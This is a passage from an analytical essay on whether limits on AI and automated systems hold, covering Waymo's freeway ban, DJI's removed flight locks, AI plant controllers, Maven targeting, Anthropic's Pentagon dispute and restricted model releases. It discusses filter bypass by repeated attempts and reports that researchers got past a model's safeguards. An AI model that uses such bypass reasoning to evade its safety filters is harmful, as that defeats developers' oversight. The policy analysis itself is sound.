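Vermeer and colleagues would also require robots to meet set levels of security. Robots might accept updates only while parked at an authorised charging station, and ignore wireless signals except from approved controllers. But people would also need an encrypted link to steer a robot away from danger, and robots would need receivers that respond to keep-away signals around places such as oil refineries. These requirements conflict, because an attacker could try to capture any channel that lets the rightful owner stop a robot. Alt and colleagues describe the same dilemma. A permanent connection makes a fleet easier to attack and reduces its owners'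 privacy, but without one, somebody may have to visit warehouses, hospitals and homes to shut the fleet down.

Vermeer and colleagues suggest banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities. They would keep weapons off civilian robots, and they say governments could ban machines that make and deliver hazardous materials without human involvement if the benefits don't justify the risk. Another option is to keep AGI out of robot controllers and use narrower AI for navigation and set tasks. Their worst case is a robot that moves freely, has dexterous hands and carries a computer able to run an AGI. They would regulate such robots carefully or ban them from sensitive places, and they would ban armed versions from civilian life.

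They find few, "if any", restrictions without an economic cost, because the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it worth buying. If each robot could do only one task, a hotel that wants its floors cleaned, its beds made and its trays carried would have to buy three machines instead of one. Bans would also be hard to enforce, since a manufacturer could follow the exact wording of a rule while defeating its purpose, and inspectors could not examine millions of machines.

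The cost probably explains why the industry is moving towards general-purpose robots. Companies are building humanoids because one machine might do many jobs, so a voluntary preference for specialised robots is unlikely to last. Vermeer and colleagues want governments to set up the necessary institutions now, while changing designs is still cheap. I think this recommendation is the strongest part of the paper, and the history of driverless cars supports it.

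### Waymo's permits

A driverless car is a robot that can only steer, speed up and brake. Its makers can also define safety mostly as not touching anything, a definition that wouldn't work for a robot that has to wash dishes.

California licenses these cars in stages. Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved in April 2026. A company must test its vehicles with a safety driver, and then without one, before it can apply to deploy them. Each testing stage requires 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles.

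Waymo went through an earlier version of these stages. In October 2018 it became the first company allowed to test cars in California with nobody at the wheel, according to Hawkins's *Waymo gets the green light to test fully driverless cars in California* (2018). A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, decides who may charge passengers, and it let Waymo run a full paid service in San Francisco in August 2023.

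Waymo added freeways last, and Transport Topics reported that it would offer freeway routes to some riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles from 12 November 2025. Nine days later, the California DMV expanded Waymo's permitted area to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News's *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Waymo still needed separate permission to carry paying passengers in the new area, according to heise's *Autonomous Cars*.

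Driverless vehicles took seven years to get from the first test to the freeway, whereas OpenAI opened ChatGPT plugins to all its paying subscribers after seven weeks.

The mileage requirement contributes less to safety than it might seem. Waymo's figures put human drivers on comparable city streets at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Over 50,000 miles, an average person would therefore have

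0.05 × 3.77 ≈ 0.19

injury crashes. If crashes happen at random, that person has about an 83% chance of finishing the distance without one. The minimum can weed out a hopeless system, but it can't show that a car is as safe as a human driver. The DMV asks for other evidence too, but much of what it needs to know can only come from years of service. Its power to withdraw a permit is therefore at least as important as its entry test.

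### Off the freeway

The DMV used that power in November 2026. Waymo had already paused its freeway service in May, after several cars drove into construction zones. It recalled and updated its software, and prepared to return to Bay Area freeways at the end of July, according to Barmann's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026).

The update didn't solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

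On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction applies to both the company's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). Waymo can still carry passengers on city streets and test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). In effect, the state moved Waymo back to the first stage for freeways only.

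Waymo then also stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must prove that its system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has not set a date for its return.

This is good evidence that access can be limited. A regulator took a valuable permission away from a rich company within a week of the Burlingame incident, although nobody had been hurt, and the company complied. The DMV had already suspended the driverless permits of Waymo's rival Cruise in October 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxis the following year.

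The decision to resume in the summer is less reassuring, because Waymo went back to the freeways with a fix that turned out not to work. Something similar may have happened with school buses. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that federal investigators are examining whether a software update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing buses that were letting children on or off. Most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed the update. Regulators seem better at withdrawing access than at judging when it is safe to restore it.

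Waymo also filed two federal recalls on 19 November, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand, and Waymo had finished updating the cars before it filed. The other concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo has no lasting fix for that problem yet, so it is keeping the cars off freeways for now. Because Waymo owns the cars and controls their software, it could impose this restriction without taking them to a garage.

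### How safe the cars are

Waymo's overall record is very good. Waymo counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against the human figure of 3.77. That is 82% fewer, or

(3.77 − 0.67) × 271.3 ≈ 841

fewer injury crashes than people would have had over the same distance. It also reports 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

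Waymo has an interest in these figures, but an independent study points the same way. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), excluded duplicate reports and minor scrapes that a person would never report to the police. That left 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. The result varied a lot by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

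IIHS could not repeat the calculation for other companies, because federal rules require them to report crashes but not miles driven. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. A regulator that relies on voluntary disclosure for such a basic number will find it hard to supervise companies that don't share it.

Neither study settles the dispute about freeways. Waymo's human benchmark excludes them, and a low average crash rate doesn't show that the cars are safe around road crews. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways too, keeping them off freeways puts some passengers at greater risk, because those passengers will now travel with human drivers.

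California's new rules let emergency officials mark out a temporary zone, and every driverless fleet's manufacturer must direct its cars to leave or avoid it, according to the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*. A company whose cars break the rule may have its permit restricted or suspended, according to Sierra Daily News. Driverless cars can also receive traffic citations (ABC7 News, *Driverless cars can now get citations*, 2026).

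### The lock that DJI removed

DJI, the largest maker of civilian drones, was removing its no-go zones while California was writing its rules for such zones. For about a decade, DJI's software had kept its drones out of restricted zones around places such as airports, prisons and power stations, unless the company unlocked the zone for the pilot. DJI also blocked flights over central Washington after one of its drones crashed on the White House lawn in January 2015.

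On 13 January 2025 DJI replaced these locks in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss. It also replaced its own map of restricted zones with official data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US airspace regulator.

DJI had sensible reasons for removing the locks. The FAA had never required them, and it holds the pilot responsible for obeying airspace rules. Most drones must now broadcast their identity and position, which helps the authorities find offenders. The locks had also delayed legitimate flights, including some by emergency services, because pilots had to ask DJI to unlock airspace that the government had already cleared them to use. DJI had made the same change in several European countries a year earlier.

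The announcement came four days after a DJI drone hit an aircraft that was fighting the Los Angeles wildfires. Brendan Schulman, a former head of policy at DJI, warned that the change could have an enormous effect, particularly among pilots who don't know the rules.

These drones have human pilots, but the old lock would have stopped an AI pilot just as well. DJI could remove it with an update because no law required it. The company bore the cost of running the locks, while much of the benefit went to airline passengers and other strangers who would never know about it. Carlsmith's argument about owners who ignore harm to outsiders fits this case well, although DJI protected the public with these locks for ten years despite having little incentive to do so.

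### AI at the controls of a plant

For years, companies have let AI run industrial equipment for narrow tasks. In 2016 Google used an AI to recommend settings for the cooling systems in its data centres. The advice saved energy, but staff found it took too much effort to carry out, so in 2018 Google let the AI control the cooling directly. This broadly fits the argument in Gwern's essay.

Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and picked the best combination that met a list of safety constraints. Google designed the AI to discard any action in which it had low confidence. The data centre's own control system checked each instruction against its own constraints before carrying it out. Operators could take over at any time, and if the AI failed, the plant switched to its ordinary control rules.

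Google also confined the AI to a narrower range of settings than the equipment could handle, knowingly giving up some energy savings for safety. The AI still saved about 30% of the cooling energy on average after several months. No regulator had told Google to set this limit. It probably did so because it would have borne the loss itself if the servers had overheated.

A chemical plant is more dangerous. For 35 days in January and February 2022, the Japanese engineering company Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let an AI control a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling them. Operators had adjusted its valves by hand because conventional automatic control could not cope with changes in waste heat and weather. The AI had to keep the product pure and the liquid at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible.

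The engineers trained the AI on a simulator and tested it against records of past operation before connecting it to the column. The plant's existing control system stayed in place. The plant formally adopted the AI in 2023, after about a year of use. Yokogawa, which sells the system, reported that the AI had cut steam use by 40% compared with manual control, but this result comes from one column in one plant.

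Each of these programs could run only the equipment it was trained for. Other companies now sell similar controllers. Phaidra, whose founders include engineers from Google's cooling project, manages cooling systems, and Imubit's neural networks adjust oil refineries. These products usually change *set points* (the target values for quantities like temperature and pressure) and leave conventional controllers to move the valves, and they do not control the interlocks.

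Language models have had a more modest role in industry so far. Siemens, for instance, sells an assistant that writes code for factory controllers, and engineers check the code before installing it. This limit on the model's access depends on how good the check is, since a mistake the engineers miss could still reach the machinery.

The law regulates plant owners more than the AI they use. In the United States, owners of processes that use large amounts of highly hazardous chemicals must carry out a safety review before changing the technology or procedures. Giving an AI control of the process would normally count as such a change, but no agency has to license the AI itself. A small waterworks may have no comparable duty and nobody on its staff who could carry out such a review.

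### Advice from nine agencies

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand published guidance for such owners. It covers AI in *operational technology*, the computers that run physical plant such as power stations, waterworks and factories.

The agencies want owners to ask whether they need AI at all, and to understand how it can fail before they connect it. They advise against letting language models make safety decisions. If an AI only needs to analyse a plant's data, they prefer that the plant send the data out without giving the AI a permanent connection back into the plant. This is a stronger form of the read-only access that Du and colleagues recommend for scientific instruments. The agencies also want a person to stay responsible for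 important decisions, and the plant to be able to keep running if the AI fails.

The agencies also advise owners to find out when a supplier has built AI into equipment they are buying. This is good advice, because owners can't limit an AI they don't know they have. The agencies warn that operators may lose their skills as they come to depend on AI, which is the problem Kulveit and colleagues raised about withdrawing AI later.

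All of this guidance is voluntary, so it will mostly help owners who are already careful. A manager who is short of staff may want the AI for that reason, but will also have too few people to supervise it. The guidance also does little to stop an AI assistant on an engineer's office computer from reaching the plant's controls, unless the owner has separated the office and plant networks.

### What European law will require

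The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, turns some of these ideas into law. It covers most machines sold in the EU, including industrial and household robots. If a machine relies on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" for a safety function, such as detecting a person and stopping, an independent body must assess it before sale. Such a machine must stay within its defined task and movement space and record data about its safety decisions, and people must be able to correct it at any time.

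A manufacturer can avoid the outside assessment by using ordinary code or hardware instead of machine learning for the safety functions. This is a useful incentive to adopt the same design that protects the Berkeley beamline. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" covers a model that stops learning before the machine goes on sale.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as safety components in water, gas and electricity supply, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as machinery. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the Parliament and the member states have since backed new dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. They have also argued about whether to leave machinery to the Machinery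 Regulation alone. Alt and colleagues doubt that anyone yet has good technical ways to meet the Act's requirements for advanced robots, so the delay may have some benefit.

A change to EU liability law will arrive sooner. For products sold after 9 December 2026, the new rules treat software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective robot will be able to claim compensation from its maker without proving that the maker was careless.

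### Why some limits lasted

The cases differ in who can withdraw access, how easily people notice harm, who pays for it, and whether the owner wants the limit.

| Case | Who can withdraw access? | Would people notice harm? | Who would pay? | Does the owner want the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose robots | Regulators, mostly by recall after sale | An injury, yes; a hacked robot, perhaps not | Often unclear | Only if it costs little |
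| Waymo's cars | The DMV, within days | Yes, often on video | Mostly Waymo | Partly: one bad crash could ruin the business |
| DJI's flight locks | Only DJI controlled the locks | A collision, yes; most near misses, no | Mostly the pilot | No: the locks annoyed customers |
| Google's cooling | Google | Yes, its own staff would | Google | Yes |
| Chemical plant | The owner; a regulator in serious cases | An explosion, yes; slow damage, perhaps not | The owner, but also workers and neighbours | Yes, against large accidents |

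Google and DJI both set limits that no law required, but only Google had much to lose by removing them. An owner's self-interest can therefore be enough to keep a limit in place when the damage would fall on the owner. It protects strangers poorly, because the owner can change its mind, as DJI did.

A regulator can make up for that only if its authority covers the system itself, not just the operator. The FAA has broad power over drone pilots, but DJI didn't need its permission to remove the locks. The DMV's permit covers the driverless system, so the agency could ban it from freeways while still allowing it on city streets. Without such a permit, an official who wants to stop one dangerous use may have to choose between issuing a warning and fighting a long battle over a recall.

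The DMV's job was much easier because the harm was visible. Other drivers saw a taxi drive through traffic cones and filmed it. Few people would notice an AI gradually wearing out a pump, or a household robot sending pictures to a stranger. To detect those harms, regulators would need companies to keep records and hand them over, and IIHS found this missing even for cars.

Five cases can't show which of these conditions matters most, especially because Waymo's cars meet nearly all of them. The comparison suggests that limits on general-purpose robots would be weak. These robots have no licensing stages, many of their possible harms are hard to see, and their makers compete by adding abilities. The new European rules will help with liability and some safety functions, but they don't create anything like the DMV's power to move a whole fleet back a stage.

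Even a regulator with that power would need a practical way to use it. Waymo could take every car off the freeways because it owns them all. A company that has sold humanoids to thousands of households can't do the same unless it keeps a connection into each home. Governments could require companies to lease the most capable robots instead of selling them, so that one accountable owner could switch them off. But that owner's control system would then be an attractive target for the attackers RAND worries about.

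## Weapons and military systems

Weapons are a hard test of whether limits on AI can hold, because armed forces own their weapons, largely write their own rules for using them, and may face rivals who are trying to kill their troops. California, by contrast, could order Waymo off the freeways because the regulator was separate from the company.

Gwern argued that human checks take time, but in war the enemy also tries to disrupt them. A drone with a distant pilot needs a radio link, and Russia and Ukraine both jam such links. An army that keeps a person in control may therefore lose the drone, rather than the few minutes a company might lose. Both countries have responded by giving some drones software that can keep following a target after the signal fails.

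### What Maven does

The Maven Smart System, the AI system with the largest known role in American strikes, brings satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports together in one program. It doesn't fire weapons. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to have software search drone video for vehicles, buildings and people. Google worked on the project at first but let its contract lapse after employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, now supplies the system under a contract that Air Force Times puts at $1.3 billion.

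Senior officials said that Maven identified top-priority targets in Iran and helped to choose the weapons, as Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports. The details are secret and probably vary between units, but software and people typically divide the work like this:

| Step | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Gather | Combines images and reports | Keep the records of each site up to date |
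| Find | Marks and ranks possible targets | Check the marks and nominate targets |
| Match | Suggests available weapons | Choose the weapon and plan the strike |
| Approve | Passes the file along | A commander decides, with legal advice |
| Fire | Sends the order to the unit | A crew launches the weapon |
| Assess | Helps to compare images from before and after | Judge what the strike hit |

According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, staff can plan a strike in Maven by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that an army corps using Maven in exercises roughly matched the best targeting team of the 2003 Iraq war, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000.

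The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and that the total reached 13,000 within a month. The first day's pace was about one target every 86 seconds.

Reviewers may have examined the targets properly even at that pace. If each target needed ten minutes of review, seven reviewers working around the clock could check 1,000 targets in a day. Staff may also have prepared many of the files long before the war. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window to check that each target was legitimate.

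Feldstein also thinks leaders have confused speed with victory. By July the American commander in the region had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet the war went on. If Feldstein is right, connecting AI to weapons helped less than commanders expected. This only slightly weakens the case that AI will be given access by default, because armies act on what they expect.

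### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, at least one Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor counts 156 civilians killed, including 120 children, and other reports range from about 150 to 175 deaths. The school had been open for several years and had its own website. President Trump tried to blame Iran, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had still not directly accepted blame. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

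Most public information about the cause comes from officials talking to reporters. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note and the military's computer systems didn't share information. Semafor's sources blamed people instead of AI. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers with old information had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

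These accounts conflict less than the headlines about them do. People failed to correct a record, and the targeting process then quickly produced a strike based on the error.

Anthropic is involved because its model Claude was reportedly running inside Maven. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that Claude apparently did not play a decisive part in choosing the school.

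Militaries made such mistakes long before they had AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up such errors.

Faster targeting can kill more civilians even if the AI makes no errors of its own. Suppose that one target record in 1,000 wrongly lists a civilian building as military. A staff that strikes 1,300 targets in a month would hit about one such building, and a staff that strikes 13,000 would hit about 13. An army could instead use the time it saves to check each target again, but Lewis says militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm.

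Users of coding agents approve dangerous commands because they stop reading the prompts. If the officials' accounts are right, human approval failed at Minab because the file itself was wrong, so a reviewer could have read every word and still approved the strike. Review protects people better when the reviewer has a separate source of information, such as a recent satellite image.

### Anthropic's two conditions

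Before the war, Anthropic had tried to limit what the Pentagon could do with Claude. The company had relaxed its usual terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions in its contracts, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the dispute from the appeals court's opinion:

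- In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.
- On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that Anthropic accept such a term within three days.
- On 26 February Anthropic refused.
- On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", a finding that let the Pentagon exclude it from its own systems and its contractors' work for them.
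- On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Hours before the strikes on Iran, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. The military still used it to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). Claude was so deeply built into the Pentagon's systems that replacing it would take months. The president's order could not remove it overnight, which should worry anyone who relies on being able to revoke an AI's access.

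The government refused Anthropic's conditions on the grounds that a supplier's restrictions could interfere with essential military operations. The argument has some force, since voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive and a commander needs to know that the software will work in battle. But Anthropic's terms restricted only two uses, and a company doesn't normally have to sell a product for every lawful purpose.

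In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continued use of Claude was a national-security risk. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026) interprets the ruling as accepting Hegseth's point about a supplier's restrictions.

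The Pentagon treated a supplier's restrictions as a danger to the customer, and the court let it exclude the supplier. A developer that wants to sell to armed forces now has a reason to give up control of how people use its models. This is a problem for structured access, Shevlane's proposal that developers keep that control.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The ruling still stood in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the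 executive in three major cases since 2018.

A rehearing might restore Anthropic's right to sell to the government, but it wouldn't make the Pentagon accept the two conditions. The Pentagon can also buy elsewhere. In a lawsuit over one of Elon Musk's data centres, the government said it had used Musk's AI, Grok, for strikes on Iran, as Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*, reports. If four companies could supply a suitable model and each would hold out with probability 80%, the chance that all four hold out is

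0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 41%.

The real chance is probably lower, because the others have now seen what happened to the first company that refused.

A developer therefore has little power to limit a government that has other suppliers. It can cause some delay and keep its own model out of a use it objects to, but it loses the customer by doing so. It may also be unable to tell whether a customer is following its terms, especially when the work is secret. Congress could do much more by writing the two prohibitions into law. They would then bind every supplier, and the government could no longer object that a private company was making military policy.

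### The Pentagon's own rule

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The current text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

That phrase doesn't require a human in the loop. The directive permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. If an officer sends a drone against a particular column of tanks, the officer has selected the target. If the officer tells it to attack any tank of a certain model, the drone selects the target and counts as autonomous.

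Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon stays within the time and area its commander intended, and that it stops or requests instructions if it can't. As written, these rules are a serious check, and they are stricter than any that apply to household robots.

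The directive has large exceptions. It doesn't require the senior review for semi-autonomous weapons, or for supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming weapons. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", which is when commanders will most want to skip it. The directive also doesn't cover cyber operations, although hacking software is among the most dangerous tools an AI can have.

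The directive also leaves out systems that are not weapons. Maven recommends targets but doesn't attack them, so the directive probably doesn't apply to it. Even if Maven counted as part of a weapon, the semi-autonomous category includes software that finds and ranks targets, as long as an operator selects them. The senior review therefore probably wouldn't have examined the targeting process that led to Minab.

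Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving the key phrase as ambiguous as it was in 2012. Some flexibility makes sense, because a system that shoots down missiles has to act faster than a person can, whereas a strike on a building can usually wait. But the Pentagon decides what is "appropriate" and can rewrite the directive without Congress's approval, so the limit is self-imposed, like DJI's flight locks.

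### Geneva and the new command

International rules could bind the Pentagon. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. In 1995 its members agreed to a useful ban on lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely.

A treaty on autonomous weapons has broad support. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). A Peruvian ambassador had proposed that formal negotiations begin and produce a draft by 2028. Partway through the November conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

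Just before 5 a.m. on 21 November, the conference agreed only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to a Guardian report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The Guardian blamed Russian objections for the weaker outcome, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blamed both Russia and the United States.

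A rule is very hard to adopt because all 128 parties must consent to it. The objectors include powerful military states, whose participation matters most.

The states that want a treaty could leave the convention's process and write one among themselves, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did in 1997. That treaty led to the destruction of tens of millions of mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states withdrew after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine so that they could use mines again. A treaty without the main military powers can still do a lot of good, but some of its members may leave when they feel threatened.

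The Pentagon is reorganising to adopt drones faster. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Officials aim to have it operating by 1 October 2027. A new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress, but the officials in charge wrote that if Congress doesn't act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

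The command's approved mission is to build cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers. With a four-star headquarters pressing for faster adoption, the officials who review autonomous weapons will probably face more requests and more pressure to decide quickly. The command's creation doesn't mean the Pentagon has decided to let machines choose whom to kill, because people may remotely pilot many of these weapons.

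### The nuclear exception

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made similar commitments in 2022. The agreement between the United States and China on this limit is probably the best evidence that competing governments can keep AI away from a dangerous tool.

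Both sides gave up very little in the agreement, though. American submarines can retaliate days after an attack, so a president gains almost nothing from a machine that launches a few minutes sooner. Leaders also have good reason to want to make the decision themselves, since nuclear weapons already have coded locks to stop anyone else from making it. And if a machine launched by mistake, the other side would retaliate against the country that built it.

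Conventional weapons differ from nuclear weapons because speed and jamming give armies a reason to remove human operators, and because the victims of a mistake are usually foreigners. The families in Minab, for example, had no influence over the Pentagon's targeting process. Carlsmith's account of owners who ignore harm to outsiders therefore fits conventional weapons better than nuclear war.

Still, not every conventional limit has collapsed. The Pentagon's directive has allowed autonomous weapons since 2012, so fighting the war did not require violating it. Limits loosened most clearly in the contracts, where the Pentagon replaced a supplier that wanted two prohibitions. In Geneva, states failed to create a new limit but did not abandon an existing one.

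The 2024 statement is not a treaty and has no inspections. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warnings and advice a leader receives beforehand. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles and ground radar showed nothing.

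Unlike Petrov, the reviewers of the Minab file apparently had no second source to check. If an AI system combined every sensor into one assessment, a president with ten minutes to decide might not have one either, and the United States and China could still truthfully say that a person was in control. A stronger agreement would require each country to keep at least one source of warning that doesn't pass through the AI.

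## Restricted release of the strongest models

Hacking software is easy to copy, so its owners can't secure it the way governments secure nuclear weapons. In 2026, AI companies and the US government tried to control who could use the AI models that were best at hacking.

A limit on a model covers every tool its users might connect to it, including tools with no access controls of their own. But it doesn't affect other models, and a competitor may soon release one that is almost as good.

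### Four ways to hold a model back

A developer can offer a model only to selected customers, a strict form of Shevlane's structured access. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, Anthropic released it only to selected government and technology partners, so that companies running critical infrastructure could find and fix their own flaws. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reports that by early June the programme, Project Glasswing, had about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries.

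A developer that wants more customers than it can vet individually needs identity checks. Anthropic planned a "trusted access program" to open the model's biology and cyber-defence abilities to verified researchers at universities and companies. Such checks can confirm a user's employer or nationality but not their intentions. People outside the approved groups have also gained access to restricted models.

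Filters let a developer sell a model widely while blocking its most dangerous uses. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and stop the model from answering if a request looks harmful. Anthropic deliberately makes them block many requests that are probably harmless, so a user who gets slightly past the filter will usually reach only harmless material.

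Anthropic accepts that no filter is perfect. Suppose a filter stops 99% of harmful requests, and somebody tries 100 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

Repeated attempts should also be easy to notice if someone monitors for them. Anthropic therefore requires 30-day retention of customer data for Claude Fable 5, the filtered model it released in June, to study and stop misuse.

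Finally, a developer can keep a model for its own staff. This is the narrowest form of release, but the staff may give the model more powerful tools than any customer would.

### Nineteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions: Fable 5, with strong filters, for everyone, and Mythos 5, with fewer filters, for Glasswing partners only. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model this disruptive.

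Anthropic's restriction on the April model ended quickly. The public got a model with similar general ability, but the company still tried to reserve the hacking ability for selected users. How well this limit worked depended on the filters.

Three days later, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both versions, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone. An identity check might have let American customers keep their access. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they now need such checks.

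The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the problem narrow and warns that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. Anthropic later tested whether eight other models could reproduce the most worrying result in Amazon's report, and all of them could, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

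Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from that finding. If it is correct, withdrawing Fable 5 didn't keep this result from attackers, because they could get it elsewhere. The government could reply that one failure might lead to a worse one, and that it couldn't safely leave the model on sale while it found out.

Mythos 5 had fewer filters than Fable 5 but came back first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore it to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). This makes sense if the government trusted those users more than it trusted the filters. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

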